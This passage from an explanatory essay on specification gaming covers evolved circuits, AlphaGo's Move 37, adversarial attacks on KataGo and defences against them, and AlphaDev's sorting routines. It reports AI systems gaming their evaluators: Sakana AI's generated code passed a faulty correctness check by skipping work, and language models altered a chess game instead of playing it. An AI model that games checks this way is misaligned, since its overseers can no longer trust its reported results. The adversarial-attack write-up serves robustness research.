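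A test directly shows only that a circuit works under the conditions of the test. Its performance under other conditions has to be inferred, and that inference is stronger for some designs than for others. Thompson explains that human designers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise nobody could work out what the whole would do. In a digital circuit, one such restriction is a clock, which gives every cell time to settle before the next step. These rules make small physical differences between chips largely irrelevant, so a test on one chip is good evidence about the next. Thompson deliberately removed the rules, which made the circuit smaller but made a test on one chip weaker evidence about others.

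Understanding how a circuit works can partly make up for limited testing. Each test burst lasted only half a second, so the score could not show whether the circuit would misbehave after a month. Later analysis found that its logic returned to the same fixed state whenever the input went high, which makes it very unlikely to drift slowly into some new behaviour.

Modern chips show the same dependence. Thompson's chip was discontinued soon after his experiments, and other manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret, so researchers could not easily repeat the work. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used a newer chip whose format others had decoded. They first built an oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model, where it ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. They then evolved an oscillator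 on one chip and loaded it onto others. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a very different frequency on a third. On its original chip, heating to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned after cooling.

Their score has a weakness like that of Layzell's. It rewarded circuits whose output rose past 2 volts close to a target number of times in one second, but it did not measure whether the pulses were evenly spaced. The winning circuit's output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and its measured frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz from the target. Whitley and colleagues suggest that the one-second test may have been too short to enforce regularity.

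Thompson's task can also be repeated on new hardware. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a tone discriminator evolved on the same family of chips that Whitley and colleagues used.

### Evolving under varied conditions

Thompson regarded over-specialised circuits as the main unsolved problem of his approach, and he planned to address it by varying the conditions during the search. In 1996 he proposed using about ten chips of the same type but from separate batches, keeping them at different temperatures with electric heat pumps and supplying them with a range of voltages. Each circuit would run on all the chips at once and be scored on its performance across all of them. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would do well on only one test in ten. Since the chips would work in parallel, the search would take no longer.

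According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson later built a controlled environment for this purpose, called the Evolvatron, which they trace to his *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He continued the work with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

The ST5 team applied the same logic when it scored each antenna several times with small random errors in its shape. Both methods make an unstated requirement part of the specification, so the search favours designs that meet it. Thompson hoped that, with enough variety, evolution would more easily produce a general circuit than one specialised for every condition at once. He did not promise success, because no experiment can include every combination of conditions. Someone also has to choose which conditions to vary. Temperature and supply voltage are obvious candidates,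 but a designer would probably not think to include a soldering iron on the next bench.

Another option is to let the circuit keep evolving after installation. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes electronics that could redesign themselves in place, for missions where temperatures fall below −220 °C or rise above 470 °C. As a rough guide to the time involved, Thompson needed 100 generations when he moved his circuit to a new region of the chip, which would take about seven hours at five seconds per test and 50 circuits per generation. This approach does not require one circuit that works everywhere, but the spacecraft has to carry the test equipment, since the search cannot continue without scoring the circuits.

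## AlphaGo's Move 37 and what counts as winning

With Thompson's and Layzell's circuits, people had to decide which unstated conditions were part of the task. Go seems to avoid this problem because its rules determine the winner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. They capture stones by completely surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in Seoul by four games to one. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game became a standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed.

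### A stone on the fifth line

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Go players learn to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played one on the fifth, which leaves the opponent room to build territory along the fourth line. Players had traditionally thought this gave away too much.

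Dharna and colleagues collected two first-hand accounts from the AlphaGo team. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Move 37 shocked Go players enough that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot was watching in DeepMind's London office, where his colleague Lucas Baker was explaining the moves. Baker paused, tried to work out the reason for the move, and said he would not expect to see it in a human game. People there spent the next hour or two guessing at the program's plan. So the people who had built AlphaGo could not tell from the move alone whether it was very good or a mistake.

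### How the program could choose an unlikely move

AlphaGo-style programs combine a search with two learned networks. The policy network gives each possible next move a probability, and the value network estimates how good a position is for the player. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, using both networks to select which continuation to explore next.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, set out the rule for walking down this tree. When it is the program's own turn, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

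average value of c + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

Here, P(c) is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of positions already in the tree from the current position onwards, n(c) is the number of those that come after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the second adds a bonus for moves the search has explored little.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a human player making Move 37. This is a prediction about human play and does not measure how good the move was.

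Suppose a policy network gives a move a probability of 0.0001, the constant α that scales the exploration bonus is 1, and values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. When the tree holds about 10,000 positions, the bonus for the untried move is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. At a million positions, it is 0.0001 × √1,000,000 = 0.1, which may be enough to get the move a first look. If the search looks at it 100 times, the bonus falls to about 0.001. After that, the search will keep returning only if the positions that follow score well. The program plays the candidate with the most positions searched under it, so a move that people would almost never play can still be chosen if the search keeps finding good results behind it.

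### When the reward is the outcome

Krakovna and colleagues took their example of a desirable surprise from Go, which is the easy case for the divergence test. AlphaGo's reward depended on whether it won, and winning was what its designers wanted. In the notation introduced earlier, J and J\* are the same function, so raising J cannot lower J\*.

The match was also a fair check. AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself, and its training had not optimised against Lee. It could only make legal moves, whereas language models told to beat a chess engine have altered the game instead of playing it.

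Even here, someone could have wanted a little more than a win. AlphaGo gained nothing from a larger margin, so when it was far ahead it sometimes gave points away at the end of the game. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* found this annoying and pointed out that people generally do care about the final score. But the rules of Go give no extra credit for a big win, so these moves satisfied both the specification and any ordinary idea of winning. A later program, KataGo, slightly favors winning by more.

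### Whether the move was good

The divergence test applies to a result, which here was the outcome of the game. A player can win a game despite a bad move, and AlphaGo won three other games of the match without Move 37.

Not everyone who has praised Move 37 was neutral. Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, calls it brilliant, says it formed a pattern in the middle of the board that ended up winning the game, and adds that Go players now consider such a move reasonable. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a paper about finding ideas that people could learn from game-playing programs, calls the move "an exceptionally strong, novel idea" and uses it as its main example of knowledge found only in machines.

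Professionals have tended to comment on AlphaGo's play as a whole. Lee said its moves made him wonder whether the moves he had known were right. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that humans had spent thousands of years improving their tactics, and computers had shown them to be "completely wrong".

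Stronger engines also sometimes disagreed with human convention. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had defeated Ke. Silver says it rediscovered the standard human corner sequences during training, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. This makes it more believable that a rule about the third and fourth lines could be wrong, but it doesn't show whether Move 37 was a good move. A direct test would give the position to a stronger engine and compare the chances of winning after Move 37 with those after the moves a professional would have considered.

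### What happened to human play

Shin, Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison for professional players in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023). They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they had KataGo simulate 10,000 game patterns and compared the win rate of the player's move with that of the program's best move. The smaller the loss in win rate, the higher the move scored on their index of decision quality.

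The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. In each game, Shin and colleagues also identified the novel move, the first to produce a sequence not found in any earlier game in their data. After the programs arrived, novel moves tended to come earlier in the game.

They then estimated how move quality depended on the period and on whether the move was novel, allowing for differences between players and between stages of the game. Their figures work out as follows, with an ordinary move from before the superhuman programs set to zero.

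| Points on the quality index | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Any other move | 0 | +0.60 |

Novel moves used to be 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, but afterwards they were only 0.09 points worse.

Memorising the programs' moves probably doesn't explain the players' improvement alone. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but Shin and colleagues found a similar rise in quality when they analysed only the other 60%. Quality also improved between moves 21 and 50, where memorised replies would be of little use because 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.

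The timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the change, but *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play stayed fairly stable until a free engine came out in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. This suggests that having a program to study with mattered more than watching AlphaGo's match.

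Shin and colleagues' measure also has a weakness, because it uses one superhuman program, KataGo, to judge the moves of players who had been learning from others. If such programs share a mistake, a player who copied it could appear to improve. This is probably a small problem in ordinary positions, where KataGo is much stronger than any person. But KataGo has at least one serious blind spot, and other Go programs share it.

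### A win by early pass

Wang and colleagues looked for such blind spots by training programs to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not see the numbers inside the network, and it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

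The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, which makes it about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker took a small area in one corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered some weak stones through KataGo's area. KataGo could have captured most of them easily. Instead it passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game because two passes in a row end a game of Go.

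The result depends on how the game is scored. Human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they usually play on. Programs need a rule they can apply automatically, and Wang and colleagues used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard ruleset for computer Go. Under these rules, KataGo got no points for the empty space around the attacker's stones, while the attacker got points for its corner.

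In the LessWrong discussion, several Go players objected that this was not a win, because KataGo had won under any rules that people use. One argued that KataGo had done exactly what its users would want by refusing to waste moves on dead stones. Another suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules from the ones used to judge it, since its training rules did not require players to capture stones in certain secure areas.

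One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under several sets of rules and received the current rules as an input. The exception for secure areas covers only stones that could not survive even if their owner made unlimited moves in a row. The attacker's stones did not meet that condition, so KataGo would have lost under its own training rules too. The critic who had blamed a rules mismatch checked the definition and withdrew the claim. Wang and colleagues also explain in the paper that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for more human-like passing.

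This settles the question about the rules, but not whether the weakness mattered. KataGo's creator, David Wu, reportedly found that the early passes stopped once the program searched even a little. He sees the policy network as a way to suggest moves for the search to examine, and thinks it doesn't need to play well alone. *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website, similarly reports that the attack works only up to around eight visits, or positions examined, per move. At that level the attacker won about 88% of games, but only by simulating KataGo's search exactly.

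Whether the attacker was gaming therefore depends on its task. If the task was to win at Go as people play it, the attacker won only under the written rules, and KataGo's loss is an example of the neglected case in the table of four, a real success that the score misses. But Wang and colleagues wanted to find positions in which KataGo fails under the rules it had trained on, and their attacker did that.

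### A win that counts under human rules

The researchers then closed the loophole by barring KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against this version. Training a new attacker against it produced a different trick that does not depend on the scoring method.

The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. *Game analysis*, written with a strong amateur on the team, describes a typical game in which the attacker plays poor moves from the start and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% by move 9. A person would easily see the trap and avoid it. KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

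| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (barred from passing early) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (barred from passing early) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits (ordinary KataGo) | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits (ordinary KataGo) | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits (ordinary KataGo) | 72% | 50 |

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

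Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each, and other people have since used the method against several more programs. These are wins by capture, so the earlier objection does not apply, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out when the new attack appeared.

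However, the attacker is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, and *Human games*, another page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beat it convincingly. If the goal had been to train a strong Go player, with win rate against KataGo as the measure, the result would have been specification gaming, because a program that a beginner could beat would have scored almost perfectly against a superhuman opponent. Like Thompson's tone discriminator, the attacker also did much worse in a new setting. Without retraining, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

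The researchers wanted to expose a weakness in KataGo, so they were not fooled. They looked for a pattern in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the attacker. Without that pattern, a high win rate might only have meant that they had trained a better Go program.

### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated program at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated KataGo. The retrained attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

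Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's continuing programme, which added positions as people found new versions of the trick. The second alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a type of neural network, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use.

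| Defended program | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All of these attackers used some form of the ring. Another attacker beat the December 2023 program in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This trick also involves the rules, but Tseng and colleagues point out that giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo under other rules either.

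The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against, and a new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But a program that has learned to beat one version of the trick can still lose to another that looks almost the same to a person. Tseng and colleagues therefore looked beyond the win rate and also required that a robust program avoid game-losing blunders that a person would not make, a standard that none of the three programs met.

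They suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning, but it learned by playing an equally strong opponent that judged positions the same way and was therefore unlikely to try the ring. They suggest training against a far larger collection of attacks, much as Thompson hoped to evolve his circuits on several chips at different temperatures. Finding enough attacks is difficult. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

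## AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind later used the learning method behind its Go programs to write computer code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlphaDev, a program that searched for faster ways to sort a few numbers. Three numbers can arrive in only 13 orders, counting ties, so anyone can test a three-number sorting program on all of them, whereas no one can test a Go program against every opponent. It is much harder to determine whether the sorting program is faster than existing ones.

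Short sorts matter because a sorting library typically splits a long list into smaller and smaller pieces and uses a separate routine for pieces of a few items. If it cut a list of 262,144 numbers into pieces of four, it would run that routine 65,536 times. In 2022 the LLVM project, which maintains a widely used set of programming tools, put routines based on AlphaDev's work into its standard C++ library. Mankowitz and colleagues estimate that computers run these routines trillions of times a day.

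### A game of adding instructions

A processor carries out simple instructions, such as copying a value between memory and a register (a storage slot inside the processor) or comparing two values. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison came out a particular way. AlphaDev started each game with an empty program and added one instruction per turn, up to a limit. After every turn it received the program so far, along with the contents of memory and the registers after that program had run on a set of test inputs.

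The reward combined correctness and speed. For correctness, the evaluator ran the program on the test inputs and compared each output with the sorted sequence. For speed, it either penalized each instruction or measured how long the program took. AlphaDev won only if its program was both correct and fast. Measuring running time is slow, so a neural network predicted it during the search, and the system took real measurements for fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

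Mankowitz and colleagues found that a program's length predicted its running time well for fixed sorts, which always take the same number of items, but not reliably for variable sorts, which take any number up to a maximum. The fixed sorts they studied run the same instructions whatever the input, and the correlation between length and time was at least 0.98 for three to seven items. Variable sorts contain branches, where the next step depends on the input, and the correlation fell to 0.65 for up to three items, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five. A negative correlation means that longer programs tended to be faster, so a penalty on length would have pushed the search towards slow ones. The researchers therefore based the reward for variable sorts on measured time. In a separate test on a programming-contest problem, AlphaDev's program was faster than the human one even though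 it had 29 instructions rather than 13, because it used additions and subtractions in place of slow multiplications.

### Instruction counts

The best human versions of the fixed sorts were sorting networks, which compare fixed pairs of positions in a fixed order and swap the two values if they are the wrong way round. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) shows that each compare-and-swap takes four instructions: a copy of one value into a spare register, a comparison and two conditional moves. The copy is needed because the first conditional move overwrites a value that the second one uses.

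A network for three items needs three of these steps, one for four items needs five, and one for five items needs nine. Each item also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it back. The human figures in the table are therefore 3 × 4 + 6 = 18 instructions for three items, 5 × 4 + 8 = 28 for four and 9 × 4 + 10 = 46 for five.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human version |
|---|---|---|
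| Exactly 3 items | 17 | 18 |
| Exactly 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| Exactly 5 items | 42 | 46 |
| Up to 3 items | 21 | 33 |
| Up to 4 items | 37 | 66 |
| Up to 5 items | 63 | 115 |

Time is the more useful comparison for the variable sorts. When the search optimised for time instead of length, AlphaDev's programs took 3.9% less time than the human versions for up to three items, 5.3% less for up to four and 5.8% less for up to five. For each measurement, the researchers ran a program on 10,000 random inputs. They repeated the measurements on 100 machines and reported the fifth percentile, assuming that interference from other software can only slow a program down.

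Part of the gain came from a different way of sorting up to four items. The human version counts the items and then calls the sorting network for that number. If there are at least three items, AlphaDev's program sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only inserts that item in the correct position.

### A shortcut that works in one place

AlphaDev saved its instruction on three items with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Call the values in the three positions A, B and C. The network first puts B and C in order, so that B is at most C. Its remaining two steps then produce these outputs:

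- first position: min(A, B, C)
- second position: max(min(A, C), B)
- third position: max(A, C)

Since B is at most C, min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's program computes the shorter expression and uses one fewer instruction.

Suppose the list is 2, 3, 1. The first step swaps the last two values, leaving A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3. The shortcut gives min(2, 1) = 1 for the first position. The second is max(min(2, 3), 1) = 2 and the third is max(2, 3) = 3, so the sorted list is 1, 2, 3.

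The shortcut can lose a number if the first step is skipped. With A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, the first position gets min(2, 3) = 2, although the smallest value is 1. The second gets max(min(2, 1), 3) = 3 and the third gets max(2, 1) = 2. The output is 2, 3, 2, so the program has lost the 1 and duplicated the 2. The original steps would have given 1, 3, 2, which is also out of order but contains the right numbers.

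So the swap move is correct on one condition, that B and C are already in order, and the instructions before it guarantee this. Thompson's tone discriminator also worked only under certain conditions, but nobody had a full list of them. AlphaDev found a similar saving, the copy move, in a network for eight items, where earlier steps guarantee that one value is at least as large as the smaller of two others.

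### Testing every order

A program that only compares values and moves them around treats 2, 3, 1 and 20, 300, 10 identically, because every comparison gives the same result. If it correctly sorts one list for each possible ordering, including ties, it sorts every list of that length. There are 13 orderings of three items (six without ties, six with two equal values and one with all three equal), 75 of four items and 541 of five.

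Mankowitz and colleagues ran each candidate on all of these orders during the search. For sorting a few items, the evaluator therefore tested the intended outcome, whereas the Lego reward had tested a stand-in for it. They also published the finished programs with exhaustive tests so that others could repeat the check. A mistake in the testing code could still have let a bad program through, but readers can run the published programs without that code.

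The number of orders grows quickly, to 4,683 for six items and 47,293 for seven, which slowed the search. The researchers looked for a smaller set of tests using the zero-one principle, under which a sorting network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. That would reduce the tests for six items from 4,683 to 64. But the principle does not hold for programs built from separate comparisons and conditional moves. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all lists of four zeros and ones but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. Following its instructions by hand gives 2, 2, 3, 4.

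An evaluator that used the faster test without this analysis would have accepted that program, and a search that rewards short programs would have tended to favor others like it, since it had 26 instructions and a correct program needed 28. The researchers instead proved that the zero-one test is sufficient for a restricted class of programs and limited the larger searches to that class. With this approach they saved three instructions for sorting six items, two for seven and one for eight, but the search may have missed shorter correct programs outside the class.

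Ullrich and Hack, who searched for sorting programs by a different method, tested only the orders without ties. They argued that it makes no difference which of two equal items comes first. That is true, but a program can go wrong on ties in another way. Take this program for sorting two numbers, x and y, with a spare register that starts at 0:

1. Compare x with y.
2. If x is smaller, copy x into the spare register.
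3. If x is larger, copy y into the spare register and then copy x into y.
4. Copy the spare register into x.

It sorts 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly. Given 5, 5, it copies nothing into the spare register and returns 0, 5. Anyone who wanted to put a program from Ullrich and Hack's search into a library would have to test it on ties first. Their proofs that no shorter program exists still hold, because any program that sorts every list also sorts the lists without ties.

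AlphaDev's exhaustive tests also do not directly cover the code that LLVM's users run. DeepMind's researchers translated the instructions into C++, which a compiler turns back into instructions, possibly different ones. The change to LLVM's library, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, names two individual reviewers, one of whom, Nikolas Klauser, committed it on 8 April 2022. It also modified the library's own sorting test.

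The C++ version of the swap move is short enough to prove correct without running it. A comment above it states that the second and third values must already be in order. The code finds the smaller of the first and third values, m, and puts the larger in the third position. It then compares m with the second value, y. If m is smaller than y, m must be the original first value, because the original third value is at least as large as y, so m and y are already in the right places. Otherwise y moves to the first position and m to the second. Both cases leave the list sorted for any numbers, including ties.

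Complete testing is not available for everything AlphaDev wrote. Its routine for decoding VarInt, a compact format for storing whole numbers, ran about three times as fast as the human version on single values. AlphaDev's correctness reward for this routine came from 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. A VarInt can be five bytes long, so there are billions of possible inputs, and the output depends on the actual bits, not just on their order. The 80 tests are good evidence that the routine works, but they don't prove it the way the 13 tests do for sorting three numbers.

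### How much the library gained

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made LLVM's library up to 70% faster on lists of five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. The results depend on the processor and the type of number. The table shows the change in sorting time on three processors, where a minus sign means the new code took less time.

| List | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
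|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items, 32-bit integers | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% |
| 4 items, 32-bit integers | −63.9% | −57.5% | −69.9% |
| 5 items, 32-bit integers | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% |
| 262,144 items, 32-bit integers | −1.0% | −1.7% | no significant change |
| 262,144 items, 64-bit integers | −1.3% | −0.5% | −2.8% |
| 262,144 items, floating-point numbers | +1.2% | −1.6% | −0.8% |

The headline figure of 1.7% matches the result for 32-bit integers on the ARM processor. On the Intel processor, long lists of floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) took slightly longer to sort than before. According to LLVM's description of the change, the routines are meant for integers, but the condition in the code also allows floating-point numbers. The gains on long lists are small because most of the work is splitting the list, a step AlphaDev did not change.

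This table also uses a different baseline from the instruction counts. It compares AlphaDev's routines with LLVM's old code, which used branches, rather than with sorting networks. A modern processor predicts which way a branch will go and starts work early, and a wrong prediction slows it down. Its predictions are often wrong on random data, such as the lists in these tests.

Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the branch-free code and the swap move for the speedup in LLVM's new routines, but the timings suggest that the branch-free code contributed far more. The routine for four items is branch-free and uses the standard network of five compare-and-swap steps, without the swap move. It cut the time by 57% to 75% across the three processors and number types. The routine for three items, which uses the swap move, cut it by 49% to 67%.

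Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had already proposed branch-free code based on sorting networks for the short pieces in library sorts, in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015). The AlphaDev project got such code into a library whose short sorts had not changed in over a decade. For five items, the project chose a 43-instruction program over AlphaDev's shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to faster C++. Applying the swap move three times to the standard network gives 43 instructions, and LLVM's routine for five items uses the move three times.

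The branch-free routines have stayed in the library. When LLVM simplified its sorting code in August 2024, it kept them and tidied how the code chooses between them and the older versions.

*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) tested AlphaDev's routines in complete sorts, using them for the short pieces in quick sort, which repeatedly splits a list around a chosen value. On random lists, using them for pieces of three to eight items gave a speed-up of about 1.25 times at 10,000 items, and the advantage shrank as lists grew. Using them only for three to five items, the sizes in LLVM's library, made almost no difference. On already sorted lists, the routines for three to five items gave a speed-up of about 1.5 times at 10,000 items, and those for six to eight gave a similar speed-up on lists of 25,000 to a million items.

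### Shorter and faster replies

Mankowitz and colleagues also claimed to have proved that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists" for sorting three items. They had enumerated about 10³² programs in a little over three days, using rules to discard many at once. Within weeks of publication, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gave two counterexamples.

His first program has 14 instructions, but it saves space with a loop, so some of them run more than once. AlphaDev's program has no loops or branches, so one could argue that the claim covered only programs of that kind. His second program has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes the three possible comparisons, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to find each item's correct position from a small table.

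The proof was an exhaustive search over a limited set of instructions, which excluded those Neri used to build his number and read his table. Ullrich and Hack repeated the search, assuming that AlphaDev had used only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. They left out the six instructions for loading and storing, and confirmed that sorting three items takes at least 11 more, or 17 in all. The published claim is therefore true for that set of instructions but false for programs in general.

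Mankowitz and colleagues had called exhaustive search infeasible for four items. Using better ways to discard equivalent programs, Ullrich and Hack ruled out every program of 19 instructions, again without loads and stores, in two weeks on a notebook computer. The minimum is therefore 20, which the standard network already achieves, so AlphaDev's tie with the human version was the best possible result.

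Neri also challenged AlphaDev's program on speed. He wrote the ordinary three-step sorting network in plain C++, and two compilers turned it into 18 instructions. That was one more than AlphaDev's program, but his code was still faster in all his tests. After he subtracted the time spent reading the test data, AlphaDev's program took between 1.06 and 1.29 times as long, depending on the compiler and processor. Neri thought someone had very likely written the same code before.

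Ullrich and Hack could put AlphaDev's program in a wider context because they had found all 5,602 programs of minimum length for three items. They timed every one of them on one machine, along with Neri's code and several versions of their own. They did this first on lists of three and then with each program handling the short pieces inside quick sort and merge sort, a method that sorts two halves of a list and combines them. Their results, with ranks among all the programs tested, include these:

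| Program | Alone | Rank | In quick sort | Rank | In merge sort | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of the 5,602 | 5.8 ms | 1 | 759 ms | 1 | 1,223 ms | 2 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms | 1,494 | 787 ms | 1,129 | 1,297 ms | 2,113 |
| Neri's best | 7.1 ms | 4,483 | 776 ms | 546 | 1,220 ms | 1 |
| Plain C++ with swaps | 6.6 ms | 928 | 778 ms | 633 | 1,318 ms | 3,667 |
| Slowest of the 5,602 | 10.9 ms | 5,614 | 982 ms | 5,623 | 1,595 ms | 5,623 |

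Branchless programs of the same length differed in speed by a factor of almost two. Length and running time may be correlated across programs of different lengths, but a search for the shortest program can still return one that is much slower than others of the same length.

The ranking also depends on the test. Neri's best program was slower than AlphaDev's when run alone but faster inside both larger sorts. The instruction counts differ, so these were two different programs. His best when run alone was the 18-instruction C++ code, and his best inside the larger sorts was the 15-instruction program with the table. In Neri's own tests, the C++ code was faster than AlphaDev's when both ran alone, but in Ullrich and Hack's tests it was slower.

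Ullrich and Hack picked their winner from thousands of programs, so some of its lead is probably luck in the timing. They also compared the programs on one type of processor. A fairer comparison would choose the winner on one set of runs and time it again on another, preferably on several processors. Mankowitz and colleagues used ten machines during training and re-measured their finished programs on 100, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it, since both sets of measurements used the same method.

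A larger gain came from instructions, available on many processors, that directly return the smaller or larger of two values. Ullrich and Hack's best program using these took 4.57 ms for three items, against 5.80 ms for their best program with conditional moves, and the gap was wider for four and five items. Even the standard network, written with these instructions, was faster than the best conditional-move program.

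AlphaDev can still claim a narrower discovery, since it found a program of the minimum length for its set of instructions without starting from a known one. Ullrich and Hack's method found a minimum-length program for sorting three items in 97 milliseconds on a notebook, while AlphaDev's reported time was six minutes on specialised hardware. But they published a year later and knew from AlphaDev's result that a shorter program existed. Their result shows that the discovery did not need reinforcement learning, but not that anyone had made it earlier. AlphaDev's claim to have beaten the best human code on speed is weaker, because it holds only against the networks Mankowitz and colleagues chose, not against every version a person could write.

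### A speed-up that came from the evaluator

Neri's tests cast doubt on a few per cent to a few tens of per cent of speed, in code that everyone agreed was correct. In a 2025 case, the check for correctness itself failed. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a system that used language models to write and improve code for graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in machine learning. Like AlphaEvolve, a later code-searching system from DeepMind, it relied on an automatic evaluator. Sakana AI reported very large speed-ups over standard code.

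People outside the company ran the published code and could not reproduce the speed-ups. Some found that the new code was slower than the standard version. They read the evaluator and found that a fault in how it handled memory let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the full calculation. Skipping work made these programs faster, so the search had favoured them. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem within days and said it would correct its evaluator and its claims.

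Under the divergence test, these programs count as specification gaming. The timings may have been accurate, but a program's speed doesn't matter until someone has established that it gives the right answer.

Graphics code is harder to check completely than short sorts. The inputs are usually large arrays of numbers, so the evaluator can test only a sample, and it must allow for small rounding differences between correct programs. This leaves more room for mistakes in the evaluator and makes them harder to notice from the scores alone. The size of the claimed speed-ups was a warning because engineers had already worked hard on the standard code. The nearly perfect scores of Feldt's aircraft-braking software were a similar warning. People found out whether the scores were reliable only by running the programs outside the evaluator.

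## Cap sets and matrix multiplication found by program search

Like Sakana AI, Google DeepMind has built systems that pair a language model with an automatic evaluator: FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Their best-known results are mathematical objects, such as a set of points or a method for multiplying matrices, that anyone can check without running either system.

### How the search works

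Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch. The researchers supply an evaluator, a simple starting program and usually a skeleton, which is fixed code around the one function that the system may rewrite. Each round then has four steps:

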